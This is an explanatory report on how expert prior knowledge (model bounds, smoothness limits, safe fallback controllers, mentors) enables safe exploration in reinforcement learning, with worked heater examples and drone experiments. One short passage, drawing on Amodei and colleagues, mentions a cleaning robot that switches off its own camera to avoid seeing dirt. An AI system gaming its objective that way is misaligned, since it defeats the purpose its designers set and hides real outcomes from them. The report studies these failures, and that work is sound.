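# Expert prior knowledge in safe reinforcement learning: what can realistically be supplied and how algorithms use it

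## What does it mean to give a learning agent prior knowledge?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment (for a drone, its position, tilt and speed), chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The environment then moves to a new state. The dynamics describe how the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward over time. This approach suits problems with an obvious goal but no obvious way to reach it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement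 Learning*, give the example of chess, where everyone knows what counts as winning.

In the older field of optimal control, an engineer who already has the dynamics as equations can compute a good policy from them without trial and error. Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on learning robots, names the unknown dynamics as the key difference between reinforcement learning and optimal control. A reinforcement learning agent has to find out what its actions do, basically by trying them.

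A heated room is about the smallest system in which this causes trouble. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study systems of the form

x' = ax + bu + w

and mention room temperature as an everyday case. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is above 20 °C (negative if it is colder), and x' the same quantity one step later. The action u is the amount of hot air blown in, or of cold air if u is negative. The number a is the share of the present deviation that survives to the next step, b is the number of degrees that one unit of air adds, and w is random disturbance, such as somebody opening a door. The agent should keep the room near 20 °C on little energy, and the room must stay between 15 and 25 °C. The agent does not know a or b.

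### Why trying things out is dangerous

Many learning algorithms explore partly at random. Under the common "epsilon-greedy" scheme, the agent usually takes the action that looks best so far but occasionally picks one at random. The scheme works because the agent tries everything given enough time, but this also means it will at some point blow hot air at full power into a room that is already at 24 °C.

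*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contrasts exploration in a video game, where a mistake loses a life, with exploration that can crash a robot helicopter or make an industrial control system fail. It adds that cleverer exploration can be worse than random exploration, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan gets into more trouble than one that acts at random. Such an agent lacks prior knowledge. In the paper's example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

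Some mistakes also prevent an agent from learning any more. Moldovan and Abbeel's early paper on the subject, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describes a grid world in which every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can always step down a cliff but cannot climb more than one level at a time, and it sees only the heights of the squares next to it. A standard explorer, which favoured unseen squares, walked down into pits and got stuck. The paper's safe explorer made a move only if the heights it had already seen guaranteed a way back, and it still mapped the whole region it could reach and return from. It could run that check only because its designers had given it the climbing rule in advance.

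For physical machines, engineers usually avoid the problem. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safety concerns and the many trials that learning takes still largely confine reinforcement learning to tasks that engineers can simulate accurately or have good demonstrations for.

### Three forms of safety constraint

A safety constraint is a condition on states or costs that must hold both during and after learning. It is harder to satisfy during learning, and many algorithms for constrained problems may violate it until they have finished learning. Safe exploration means gathering the data needed for learning without violating the constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing such a constraint, three of which matter most here.

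The strictest form forbids bad states outright. A cost c(s, a) measures the danger of taking action a in state s, and the constraint requires c(s, a) ≤ ξ at every step with probability 1, where ξ is a limit fixed beforehand. For the heater, this means the room never leaves the range from 15 to 25 °C. Random disturbance can make this impossible. If w follows a bell curve, an occasional gust will be big enough to push the room out of any fixed range, whatever the controller does. Schiffer and Janson therefore constrain the expected next state, ax + bu, which leaves out w. When the disturbance is limited to, say, one degree either way, this weakens the guarantee only slightly, since an expected temperature between 15 and 25 °C means an actual temperature between 14 and 26 °C.

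A chance constraint limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point during an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) to less than ξ. With ξ = 0.01, the room may overheat or freeze in fewer than one episode in a hundred on average. Such constraints are hard to handle directly, so most methods replace them with something easier.

The third form, one of the most popular, limits the expected total cost. The sum of c(s, a) over an episode, averaged over chance, must stay below ξ. This form is attractive because the sum has the same mathematical structure as the total reward, so the same algorithms can estimate both. Berkenkamp warns that a system can satisfy an expected constraint and still break the underlying safety condition frequently. Suppose the cost is the number of minutes per day outside the permitted range and the limit is six. A controller that stays within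 the range for 99 days and lets the pipes freeze for ten hours on the hundredth averages exactly six minutes per day.

Wachi and colleagues report an inequality that connects the second form to the third. If the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, every episode that enters an unsafe state has a total cost of at least 1. The probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is therefore at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting that expected number to 0.01 guarantees that the probability is at most 1%, but limiting it to six guarantees nothing about the probability.

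Vignola and colleagues promise safety throughout learning, as do Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Both mean that, with high probability, the expected cost stays under the limit in every episode. This guarantee involves two kinds of uncertainty. The expectation averages over the noise w, which no amount of data removes. The "high probability" covers the agent's ignorance of the dynamics, which shrinks as data come in. Prior knowledge reduces this ignorance before there are any data.

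### Which failures prior knowledge can prevent

Berkenkamp, drawing on Amodei and colleagues, names two main sources of unsafe behaviour. In the first, people know how to measure safety but the environment is unknown, so nobody can tell beforehand whether a policy is safe to run. In the second, the objective is missing or wrong, so the agent would behave badly even with a perfect model of the world. Amodei and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot can fail in both ways. While trying out ways to mop, it might push a wet mop into an electrical socket because it can't predict the result. It might also switch off its own camera to avoid seeing dirt, even if it could predict the consequences perfectly, because its objective is wrong.

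The prior knowledge discussed in the rest of this report mainly helps when the environment is unknown to the agent. This problem is not entirely separate from that of a bad objective, because an expert can write down the wrong safety rule and so give the agent a bad objective.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) sorts the methods into two families. One family changes the agent's goal by maximising the worst-case reward, subtracting a penalty for risk, or adding a constraint. In the survey's example, one policy earns 311 points on average but 44 in the worst case, while another earns 310 in both, and any later reward is the same for the two policies. An agent that maximises average reward chooses the first policy, and one that maximises worst-case reward chooses the second. But the worst-case agent needs the information that a reward of 44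 is possible. Without such information, changing the goal does not prevent the agent's first encounter with each danger.

The other family changes how the agent explores, either by guiding it with a measure of risk or by using external knowledge. García and Fernández divide external knowledge into initial information that gives the learner a head start, demonstrations from which it derives a policy, and advice from a teacher while it learns. The winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition used the first kind. Its designers put copies of error-free teacher policies into the starting population of an evolutionary algorithm, which then bred better controllers from that population.

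The scheme is partly out of date. It has no separate category for smoothness bounds, and it puts uncertainty about the model's parameters in the family that changes the goal. Newer methods also combine the families. For example, Wendl and colleagues impose a constraint and use a previously trained policy to direct exploration.

### Prior knowledge as a set of possible worlds

Prior knowledge, in the broad sense, is everything about the problem that a designer tells the algorithm, or that the algorithm assumes, before the first action. Wendl and colleagues define it formally as F₀, the set of all dynamics that the agent considers possible at the start. If a simulator supplies a nominal model (an approximate description of the dynamics) and an engineer can bound its error, F₀ contains every function that differs from that model by no more than the bound. Such a set is more generally called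 a problem class. A policy counts as safe at the start only if it would be safe for every member of the class, because the agent cannot yet tell which member describes its actual environment.

Suppose an expert says that the heater's a lies between 0.8 and 1 and its b between 0.5 and 2. The room is at 22 °C, so x = 2. The hottest possible outcome of a setting u above zero is 2 + 2u, which must not exceed 5, so u can be at most 1.5. The coldest possible outcome of a setting below zero is 1.6 + 2u, which must not fall below −5, so u must be at least −3.3. Every setting between −3.3 and 1.5 is therefore safe for all values of a and b in the expert's ranges. If the true values are a = 0.9 and b = 1, the safe settings actually run from −6.8 to 3.2, so the agent starts with slightly less than half of them. Each trial then narrows the ranges for a and b, which lets the agent use more settings.

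Vignola and colleagues require such a class to be wide enough to contain the true dynamics and narrow enough that at least one policy is safe for every member of the class. Widening the class makes it more likely to contain the true dynamics but can leave fewer safe policies. If an overly cautious expert allows b to be as large as 100, the agent can try almost nothing except u = 0. With no class at all, safe exploration is, in their words, "generally ill-posed", and this claim has a short proof.

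Older exploration algorithms aim to learn in practically any environment, which requires them to try everything. An agent that has to be safe from its first action instead reasons about a class of environments that someone must specify beforehand.

### What an expert can supply

The most direct way to supply prior knowledge is to list the safe states, but Moldovan and Abbeel noted early on that this suits only systems simple enough for an expert to draw up the list. They give the example of a robot helicopter, for which experienced pilots can specify ranges of angles, positions and speeds within which it would land safely if the controls were shut down. Amodei and colleagues similarly argue that hard-coded safety manoeuvres work when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but doubt that such manoeuvres would suffice for an agent running a power grid. Most other kinds of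 prior knowledge are attempts to provide useful information when nobody can write such a list.

| Kind of knowledge | What the expert supplies | Example for the heater | What the algorithm does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | A limit on how steeply outcomes can change, or on how complicated the unknown function can be | One more unit of air changes the next temperature by at most 2 degrees | Infers that settings close to a safe one are safe too |
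| Model | A nominal model and a bound on its error | x' = 0.9x + u, correct to within half a degree | Predicts the worst outcome of an action before trying it |
| Fallback policy | A policy known to be safe, though usually not good | The old thermostat | Returns control to it when a new action looks too risky |
| Rules | A specification: a safety rule in a formal language that a machine can check | Never blow hot air for more than three steps in a row | Blocks or replaces actions that would break the rule |
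| Structure | Which quantities affect which, or the form of the equations | The next temperature depends only on x and u, and linearly | Has fewer unknowns to learn, and so needs fewer trials |
| Access to a mentor | Answers or interventions during learning | A caretaker who says whether a setting is safe | Asks before it acts, or between episodes |

The rows overlap. A shield, a component that blocks forbidden actions, has to predict what an action will lead to, so Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) describe a family of methods in which the shield relies on at least a partial model of the environment. Wendl and colleagues use knowledge from three rows: known limits on the steepness and complexity of the dynamics, a set of plausible models, and a safe policy. Vignola and colleagues make much the same assumptions and represent the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that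 predicts an unknown function and the uncertainty of its predictions. Both groups have run their methods on real hardware.

A method can require too much prior knowledge. Berkenkamp objects that methods which rely on human supervision, or on a known backup strategy in every state, often assume that the problem is already solved. He requires only a safe starting point, meaning enough knowledge to control the system from its initial state without breaking a constraint, even if it performs badly. For a car that has to drive fast and stay on the track, standing still would be enough. The agent must then learn how to get from standing still to driving well.

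### Three tests

Three questions apply to every row of the table. The first is whether an expert can state the knowledge. A pilot can give a range of safe tilt angles, but it is much less clear who could state the RKHS norm of a helicopter's dynamics, which is a measure of their complexity. Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues both assume that a bound on this norm is known. How the expert is asked also matters. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* favours asking people only whether an action is safe or unsafe, on the grounds that they find it more natural to answer yes or no than to give a number.

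Kinds of prior knowledge also differ in how easily they can be checked before the agent acts on them. An engineer can check the old thermostat by watching it run for a winter. A smoothness limit is harder to check. Measurements can refute it by showing a steeper change than it permits, but no finite number of them can confirm it, since the steep place may lie between two measurements.

Prior knowledge is misspecified when the true environment lies outside the assumed class, and the agent can then violate a constraint even if its calculations are correct. Suppose the heater is stronger than the expert believed, with b = 3 and a = 0.9. At 22 °C, the agent chooses u = 1.5, the largest setting it has certified as safe. The expected temperature one step later is 26.3 °C, so its first action breaks the constraint. A smaller first step of u = 0.5 would have brought the room to an expected 23.3 °C,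 where the expert's ranges allow at most 23 °C. That excess of 0.3 °C would have revealed the mistake while the room was still safe, provided the random disturbance was small enough for the excess to be noticeable.

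## Why can no agent learn safely from nothing?

The proof starts from the heater equation x' = ax + bu + w and removes everything the expert said about it, so a and b could be any numbers. The safety constraint still requires the expected next state, ax + bu, to stay within fixed limits. Whatever action u the agent picks, a and b could equal kx and ku for any number k. The expected next state would then be k(x² + u²), which exceeds the limits if k is large enough. Every action is therefore unsafe in some possible environment, and the agent has no data yet to rule that environment out.

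The only exception is x = 0 with u = 0. A room at exactly 20 °C with the heater off has an expected next temperature of 20 °C, whatever a and b are. Schiffer and Janson start their system at this point, but the exception lasts only one step because the random disturbance then moves the state away from zero. From there, every action, including doing nothing, breaks the constraint for some a and b.

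The heater is an easy case, because only two numbers are unknown and each measurement helps narrow them down. An agent that does not know the equation is linear learns nothing about new actions from old data. For any record of past steps, some possible environment would have produced the same record but would make the next untried action disastrous. At best, the agent could repeat what has already worked.

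Many of these environments are absurd, such as one where a heater warms a room by a thousand degrees in one step, but ruling them out means supplying prior knowledge. The practical question is how much of it the agent needs.

### How much is enough for a linear system?

Schiffer and Janson answer this for the one-dimensional system in two papers from 2024 and 2025. They assume that the dynamics are linear and that the agent knows the noise distribution. They also assume that an expert can supply an interval containing a, an interval containing b, and an initial controller (a rule for choosing u) that is safe from the start. From every state the system is at all likely to reach, this controller must keep the expected next state inside the limits, with a small margin.

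The margin leaves room for experiments. In the opening phase of the 2025 algorithm, the agent follows the initial controller but adds a small random push, up or down, to each action. Without the pushes, an agent using a controller u = −Kx could not work out a and b separately from the data, because the next state would be (a − bK)x plus noise, and many pairs of a and b give the same a − bK. The margin equals the effect of one push, and both shrink as the planned number of steps, T, grows.

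Intervals for a and b are not always enough to make safe control possible. Suppose the expected next state must lie between −1 and 1, the current state is x = 1, a lies between 1 and 1.5, and b lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Without control, the deviation stays the same or grows by up to half in one step.

The agent has to push back, because u = 0 could lead to a deviation of 1.5. The push must be strong enough even if the deviation grows fast and the actuator is weak (a = 1.5, b = 0.5). This requires 1.5 + 0.5u ≤ 1, so u can be at most −1. The push must also not overshoot if the deviation does not grow and the actuator is strong (a = 1, b = 1.5). This requires 1 + 1.5u ≥ −1, so u must be at least −1.33. Any u between −1.33 and −1 is safe for every a and b in the intervals.

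If b could be as low as 0.25, the weak actuator would need a push of −2 or more, which is too much for the strong one. The tipping point is b = 0.375:

| Lowest possible b | Needed if the actuator is weak | Allowed if the actuator is strong | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | u ≤ −1 | u ≥ −1.33 | −1.33 to −1 |
| 0.375 | u ≤ −1.33 | u ≥ −1.33 | only −1.33 |
| 0.25 | u ≤ −2 | u ≥ −1.33 | none |

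The ratio between the strongest and the weakest possible actuator matters here, and it can be at most 4. Even in the last row, every environment has safe actions. For instance, with a = 1.5 and b = 0.25, any action from −10 to −2 is safe. The agent is stuck because no single action is safe in all the environments.

Not knowing the sign of b has the same effect. Suppose the expert knows how strong the actuator is but not which way it pushes, so that b lies either between 0.5 and 1.5 or between −1.5 and −0.5. If a = 1.5, no action is safe, because doing nothing leads to a deviation of 1.5 and any other action leads to a larger one under one of the two signs. But this depends on the deviation growing by itself. If a lay between 0.5 and 0.8, doing nothing would lead to a deviation of at most 0.8, and the agent could safely try any u between −0.13 and 0.13 to find out which way the actuator pushes.

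Schiffer and Janson's proofs assume a and b are positive, but only for convenience, because an agent with a safe initial controller can run it for a while and learn the signs from the data. In the example with a up to 1.5, that controller would already have to push in the right direction, so the expert would still be supplying the sign in another form. The case b = 0 remains excluded because the actions then have no effect.

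Noise further narrows the choice of safe actions. With disturbances of up to 0.2, an expected state of 1 can become an actual state of 1.2. At x = 1.2, safety requires u ≤ −1.6 if the actuator is weak (b = 0.5) and u ≥ −1.47 if it is strong (b = 1.5), so no single action is safe in both cases. The initial controller therefore has to work over a range of states wider than the limits.

### How close is this to the minimum?

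Schiffer and Janson call a problem feasible if some controller would, with high probability, satisfy the constraint for every a and b in the intervals. Every algorithm needs feasibility. They describe their own assumptions as only slightly stronger, because the initial controller must also leave the small margin, which vanishes as T grows. But the expert must also know such a controller, which may be a more than slight addition in practice, since a safe controller can exist without anyone having found it.

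If the noise is bounded and the intervals are narrow, the agent can construct the controller itself. It picks any a and b from the intervals and applies u = −(a/b)x, which would bring the expected next state to zero if those values were correct. Schiffer and Janson calculate how narrow the intervals must be for this to be safe whichever values the agent picks. For the example above, with a up to 1.5 and b no lower than 0.5, their formula allows a width of at most 0.25 even without noise. The actual intervals are up to 1 wide, but the controller u = −1.2x is safe for every a and b in them as long as the state stays within the limits. The formula is therefore sufficient for safety but can be much stricter than necessary.

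Under their assumptions, Schiffer and Janson also bound the agent's regret, which here is the extra cost over T steps compared with a good controller that knows a and b from the beginning. In their 2024 paper, they prove that an agent can keep regret from growing faster than about T^(2/3) for any subgaussian noise, meaning noise in which extreme disturbances are about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer. If the noise is large enough to carry the state across the permitted range reasonably often, the rate improves to about √T.

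The 2025 paper proves the √T rate for all subgaussian noise when regret is measured against the best "truncated linear controller". Such a controller uses u = −Kx unless that would take the expected next state past a limit, in which case it picks the action that puts the expected next state exactly on the limit. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret after a million steps would be 1,000 at the √T rate and 10,000 at the T^(2/3) rate.

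Even without a safety constraint, no algorithm can in general achieve regret better than √T, so the constraint does not worsen the rate. One reason is that enforcing the constraint produces useful data. When the noise is large, the controller often has to switch to the action that lands on the limit. These switches break the fixed relation between the state x and the action u that would otherwise make it hard to tell a from b.

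The safety guarantee holds with a probability that approaches 1 as T grows, but never with certainty, because unbounded noise can always produce misleading data. The proofs also cover only one-dimensional systems. In higher dimensions, a system may be unable to return to the safe region in one step, and Schiffer and Janson leave open whether the √T rate holds there for all noise.

Newer methods for more complicated systems require comparable knowledge in other forms. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) needs a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how steeply the danger can change between states, and uses it to expand a set of states already known to be safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also assumes a safe set, and runs only policies that are safe under pessimistic assumptions about the dynamics.

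### An agent that can rule nothing out

The opposite extreme is an agent that must do well in every environment a computer could simulate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. Their environments can change over time, depend on the whole history of past actions, and never restart after a failure.

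An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every one of these environments, its expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable from its current position. This is a weak requirement because it ignores what the agent could have achieved from earlier positions. An agent stuck in an inescapable pit still counts as optimal once it does as well as possible inside the pit.

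According to the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, which roughly means that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the latter "incapacitated", reasoning that a capable agent in the real world normally has some means of destroying itself, though they concede that the word would not suit a chess program.

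The proof depends on a lemma that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent has driven at full speed down an icy road six times, with poor results, and never does so again. Now imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one except that the seventh drive brings the highest possible reward forever after. Everything the agent has seen fits both environments, so it never makes the seventh drive in either, and stays far from optimal in the second. But it is supposed to become optimal in every computable environment, including the second one. It therefore has to drive a seventh time, and by the same argument an eighth, without end. If each drive carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 drives and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

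The theorem assumes that the real environment has no "heaven", meaning a course of action that yields nearly the highest possible reward forever. An agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that even without this assumption, all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time end up destroyed or incapacitated.

The result sets no time limit on the destruction, which could come long after any real machine would have worn out. It also applies only to agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every environment. An agent without that guarantee can stop exploring before it is destroyed. AIXI is one such theoretical agent. It assigns a prior probability to every computable environment and maximises its expected reward.

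Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either never gives a reward, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, this probability rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stays with the certain 0.5. It can stop exploring because its prior makes it unlikely that the rewards start late.

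An agent that gives up the guarantee may miss good policies forever. Restricting the problem class gives up less. No linear heater gives a penalty for six blasts of hot air and a reward for the seventh, so an agent that knows its heater is linear never has to check for this. Schiffer and Janson's agent can therefore approach the performance of its reference controller for every a and b in the intervals while staying safe with high probability. It has no guarantee of performance or safety outside the class. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

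### Are mistakes reversible?

Much of the theory of exploration avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. It assumes the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel objected in 2012 that researchers treat this assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A robot helicopter that has crashed cannot recover on its own. Cohen and colleagues add that an algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often fails only slightly when the noise isn't Gaussian, but one designed for ergodic environments can fail catastrophically in a real environment.

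Even ergodicity would not be enough for safety. An agent that overheats a room to 35 °C can keep learning because the room can cool down again, but it has still broken the constraint.

Averages make small risks of irreversible damage easy to miss. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip. A detour takes 20 steps and is safe. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the detour 80, so the direct route looks better. But a robot that always takes the direct route earns only about 8,900 points on average before it is destroyed, and a robot on the detour passes that total on its 112th trip.

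Baumann and colleagues use "ergodic" in a different sense, for rewards whose average over one endless run equals their average over many separate runs. They also point out that good learning results are possible without every state being reachable from every other, as long as the agent can leave each bad state and return to the part of the environment where the best policy operates.

Instead of making this assumption, Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to be able to return to its starting point, with at least a chosen probability, whenever someone ends the experiment, perhaps because the helicopter is low on fuel. To check this, the agent needs a prior belief that assigns a probability to each way the environment might work. The belief also has to link states to one another, so that the agent can learn something about a place before going there.

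One of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples resembles the actuator with the unknown sign. An agent considers moving to a new place and knows that there is a way back. In one of two equally likely environments the way back leads through one state, and in the other it leads through a different state. Moldovan and Abbeel count the move as unsafe because the agent does not know which way to take. They therefore require a single return policy that is reliable enough across the agent's whole belief about the environment. Planning a return in an average of the possible environments does not guarantee this, because a policy can be safe in the average environment and unsafe under the actual belief.

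Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm therefore plans with the average dynamics but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain. This gives a lower limit on the probability of return, so the guarantee holds, but the agent may skip some safe exploration. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation for environments without randomness. Its algorithm must start from a set of points already known to be safe.

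### Methods that start without prior knowledge

Some methods that use no prior knowledge reduce the number of violations during exploration, but they cannot rule out the first violation.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, say that unsafe events during training are "unavoidable" because their agent has no model of the environment. In their simplest setting, the agent chooses among several slot machines, some of which cause damage with a fixed but unknown probability. The agent keeps trying machines and permanently drops each one the first time it causes damage.

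This rule never discards a safe machine, and each unsafe one does damage at most once. A machine that causes damage with probability μ lasts for 1/μ tries on average, so the expected number of tries on unsafe machines is at most the sum of 1/μ over those machines. For machines with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the sum is 2 + 10 + 100 = 112. But the agent identifies an unsafe machine only after it does damage, so the rule is no use if the damage is fatal.

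Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, apply the idea of learning from violations to larger environments. Their agent initially treats every state as safe and discovers unsafe states only by entering them. While it explores, a statistical test monitors how often it breaks the safety rule. If violations become too frequent, exploration stops and the algorithm does the following:

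1. It draws boxes around the unsafe states found so far and builds a simplified model of the environment from them.
2. It searches this model for counterexamples, which are small parts of the model in which the agent would break the rule too often.
3. It turns the counterexamples into simulations, in which the agent practises and receives a penalty for each violation.
4. It sends the agent back to the real task with the updated policy.

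Ji and Filieri compared this with standard learning algorithms in four simulated environments. The safety rates below, where 1 would mean no violations, refer to the exploration itself:

| Environment | Standard algorithm | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with two goals to reach in order | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| Frozen lake, where the agent often slips sideways | 0.339 | 0.443 |
| The two-goal grid with continuous positions | 0.548 | 0.687 |
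| Mars rover | 0.681 | 0.775 |

The average improvement over the standard algorithms is 40.3%, with similar final rewards in most of the environments, but the best rate in the table is still well below 1. Ji and Filieri note that their algorithm can also start with an initial model or records of earlier exploration, if these are available, which would let it mark some dangerous regions before the agent's first move.

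## Can an expert say how smooth an unknown function is?

The heater had a known equation with two unknown numbers, but engineers who tune real controllers often have no equation linking a setting to its result. They can only try a setting, measure how well it works, and assume that similar settings give similar results. A learning algorithm needs that assumption as a number to determine how far the next test can be from a setting that has already worked.

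Suppose an engineer wants to improve the old thermostat by changing a single setting, x. Let f(x) be the smallest distance in degrees, over a whole day, between the room temperature and the nearer of its two limits (negative if the room goes past a limit). The engineer wants f(x) to be as large as possible and counts a setting as safe if f(x) is at least 0.5. Each test takes a day and gives a reading equal to f(x) plus some noise. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to search for the best setting with few tests. Safe Bayesian optimisation also requires every tested setting to be safe.

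### Predicting from nearby measurements

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts f at every setting and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. The user has to choose a kernel, k(x, x'), which expresses how strongly the values of f at x and x' go together. A common choice is

k(x, x') = exp(−d²/2)

where d is the distance between the two settings, measured in units known as length scales. The kernel is 1 if the settings are identical, 0.98 if they are 0.2 length scales apart and almost 0 if they are three length scales apart.

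After one test at x₁ with reading y₁ and noise variance s², the prediction at another setting x is

mean = k(x, x₁) · y₁ / (1 + s²)

variance = 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + s²)

With more tests, matrices replace the single numbers. Near a tested setting, the mean stays close to the reading and the variance is small. Far from all tests, the mean returns to 0 and the variance to 1, their values before any data.

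The confidence band at each setting runs from the mean minus β standard deviations to the mean plus β standard deviations. A cautious algorithm treats a setting as safe if the lower end of the band is above the threshold. For a reading of 1.2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the lower ends are:

| Distance from the tested setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower end, β = 2 | Lower end, β = 8 |
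|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 0.22 | 0.72 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 0.09 | −2.78 |

The choice of β determines which settings the algorithm may try. With β = 2, the engineer can move 0.2 away from the tested setting but not 0.5. With β = 8, even the tested setting fails to reach the threshold of 0.5.

At a single setting, two standard deviations cover about 95% of a bell curve. Safe exploration needs much more than this, because the band has to contain f at every setting and after every test. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a value of β that guarantees this with probability 1 − δ. They obtained it from results in a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. For noise that follows a bell curve with variance s², it is

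β = B + √(ln det(I + K/s²) − 2 ln δ)

K is the matrix of kernel values between all tested settings, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. In the example, with one test and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 3.7. The data and the noise level determine this part. The user has to supply the other part, B, which is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f.

The RKHS norm measures how complicated f is relative to the chosen kernel. The kernel centred on one setting looks like a smooth bump, and the norm applies to functions that are weighted sums of such bumps. If the bumps are centred at x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, the squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. A function that falls from 1 to −1 over three length scales has a norm of at least 1.4, and one that falls as far over 0.2 length scales has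 a norm of at least 10. Abrupt changes increase the norm because they require large bumps of opposite sign that nearly cancel out.

### How SafeOpt chooses its tests

In 2015, Yanan Sui and colleagues turned these bands into an algorithm called SafeOpt, on which much later work builds. It starts with at least one setting that the user knows to be safe and repeats the following steps:

1. It computes the band at each setting and keeps only the part that lies inside all earlier bands.
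2. It expands the safe set. If L is a Lipschitz constant for f, then f cannot fall by more than L times the distance. From a safe setting where the lower end of the band is 0.9, SafeOpt certifies every setting at which 0.9 minus this fall is still at least 0.5.
3. It marks the safe settings that could be the best, because the upper end of their band is at least as high as the best lower end anywhere in the safe set.
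4. It marks the safe settings that could expand the safe set, meaning that a reading at the upper end of their band could certify something new.
5. It tests the marked setting with the widest band and adds the reading to its data.

Early tests tend to be on the border of the safe set, where the band is usually widest. If the bands are valid, every test is safe and the algorithm eventually gets close to the best setting it can reach safely. It may miss a better setting beyond an unsafe gap, because the slope limit can't certify a setting without also certifying everything on the way there.

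The user chooses the threshold and the permitted probability of failure. The other inputs are prior knowledge:

| Input | What it describes | Where an engineer might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | At least one setting that is safe | The existing controller |
| Noise level | How far readings stray from the true value | Repeated tests of one setting |
| Kernel | How quickly the link between two settings fades with distance | Experience with similar systems |
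| Lipschitz constant | The largest change in f per unit of x | Physical reasoning or simulation |
| RKHS norm bound | The complexity of f relative to the kernel | No known general method |

### The quadrotor experiments

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt to tune a controller. They used a small four-rotor drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, which was hard to model accurately because the manufacturer kept its on-board controller secret. Berkenkamp describes the experiments in detail in his thesis.

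In the first experiment, the drone had to move one metre sideways and was scored on the following five seconds. SafeOpt tuned two numbers that set how strongly the drone reacted to errors in position and speed. The initial values gave stable but poor flight, and the search range deliberately included values that would certainly have crashed the drone. A setting counted as unsafe if it performed significantly worse than the initial one. After 30 tests, SafeOpt had mapped the safe region and found a fast, smooth response without testing an unsafe setting.

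This version of SafeOpt used less prior knowledge than the theory requires. Berkenkamp left out the Lipschitz constant and relied only on the lower end of the confidence band, because a wrong constant can make the algorithm unsafe or too conservative. He found a kernel more intuitive to specify. He also set β to 2, because the value from the proof can be too conservative for experiments. Fixing β removed the need for a norm bound.

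He chose the kernel by hand and kept it fixed. He set the length scale to 0.05, reflecting his belief that changing either number by 0.05 to 0.1 would lead to very different performance. Fitting the kernel to the data during the search would have been risky because the algorithm uses the kernel to choose its data, so a kernel that is too smooth at the start can lead to tests that never reveal the error.

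The drone did crash in a later experiment, but the cause was a danger the expert had left out of the constraint, not the smoothness assumptions. The algorithm was tuning a more sophisticated controller, and the only constraint was on how closely the drone followed its target position. Very aggressive settings satisfied this constraint but amplified measurement noise, and the drone crashed. Berkenkamp then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate. With both constraints, the algorithm stopped before reaching the dangerous settings.

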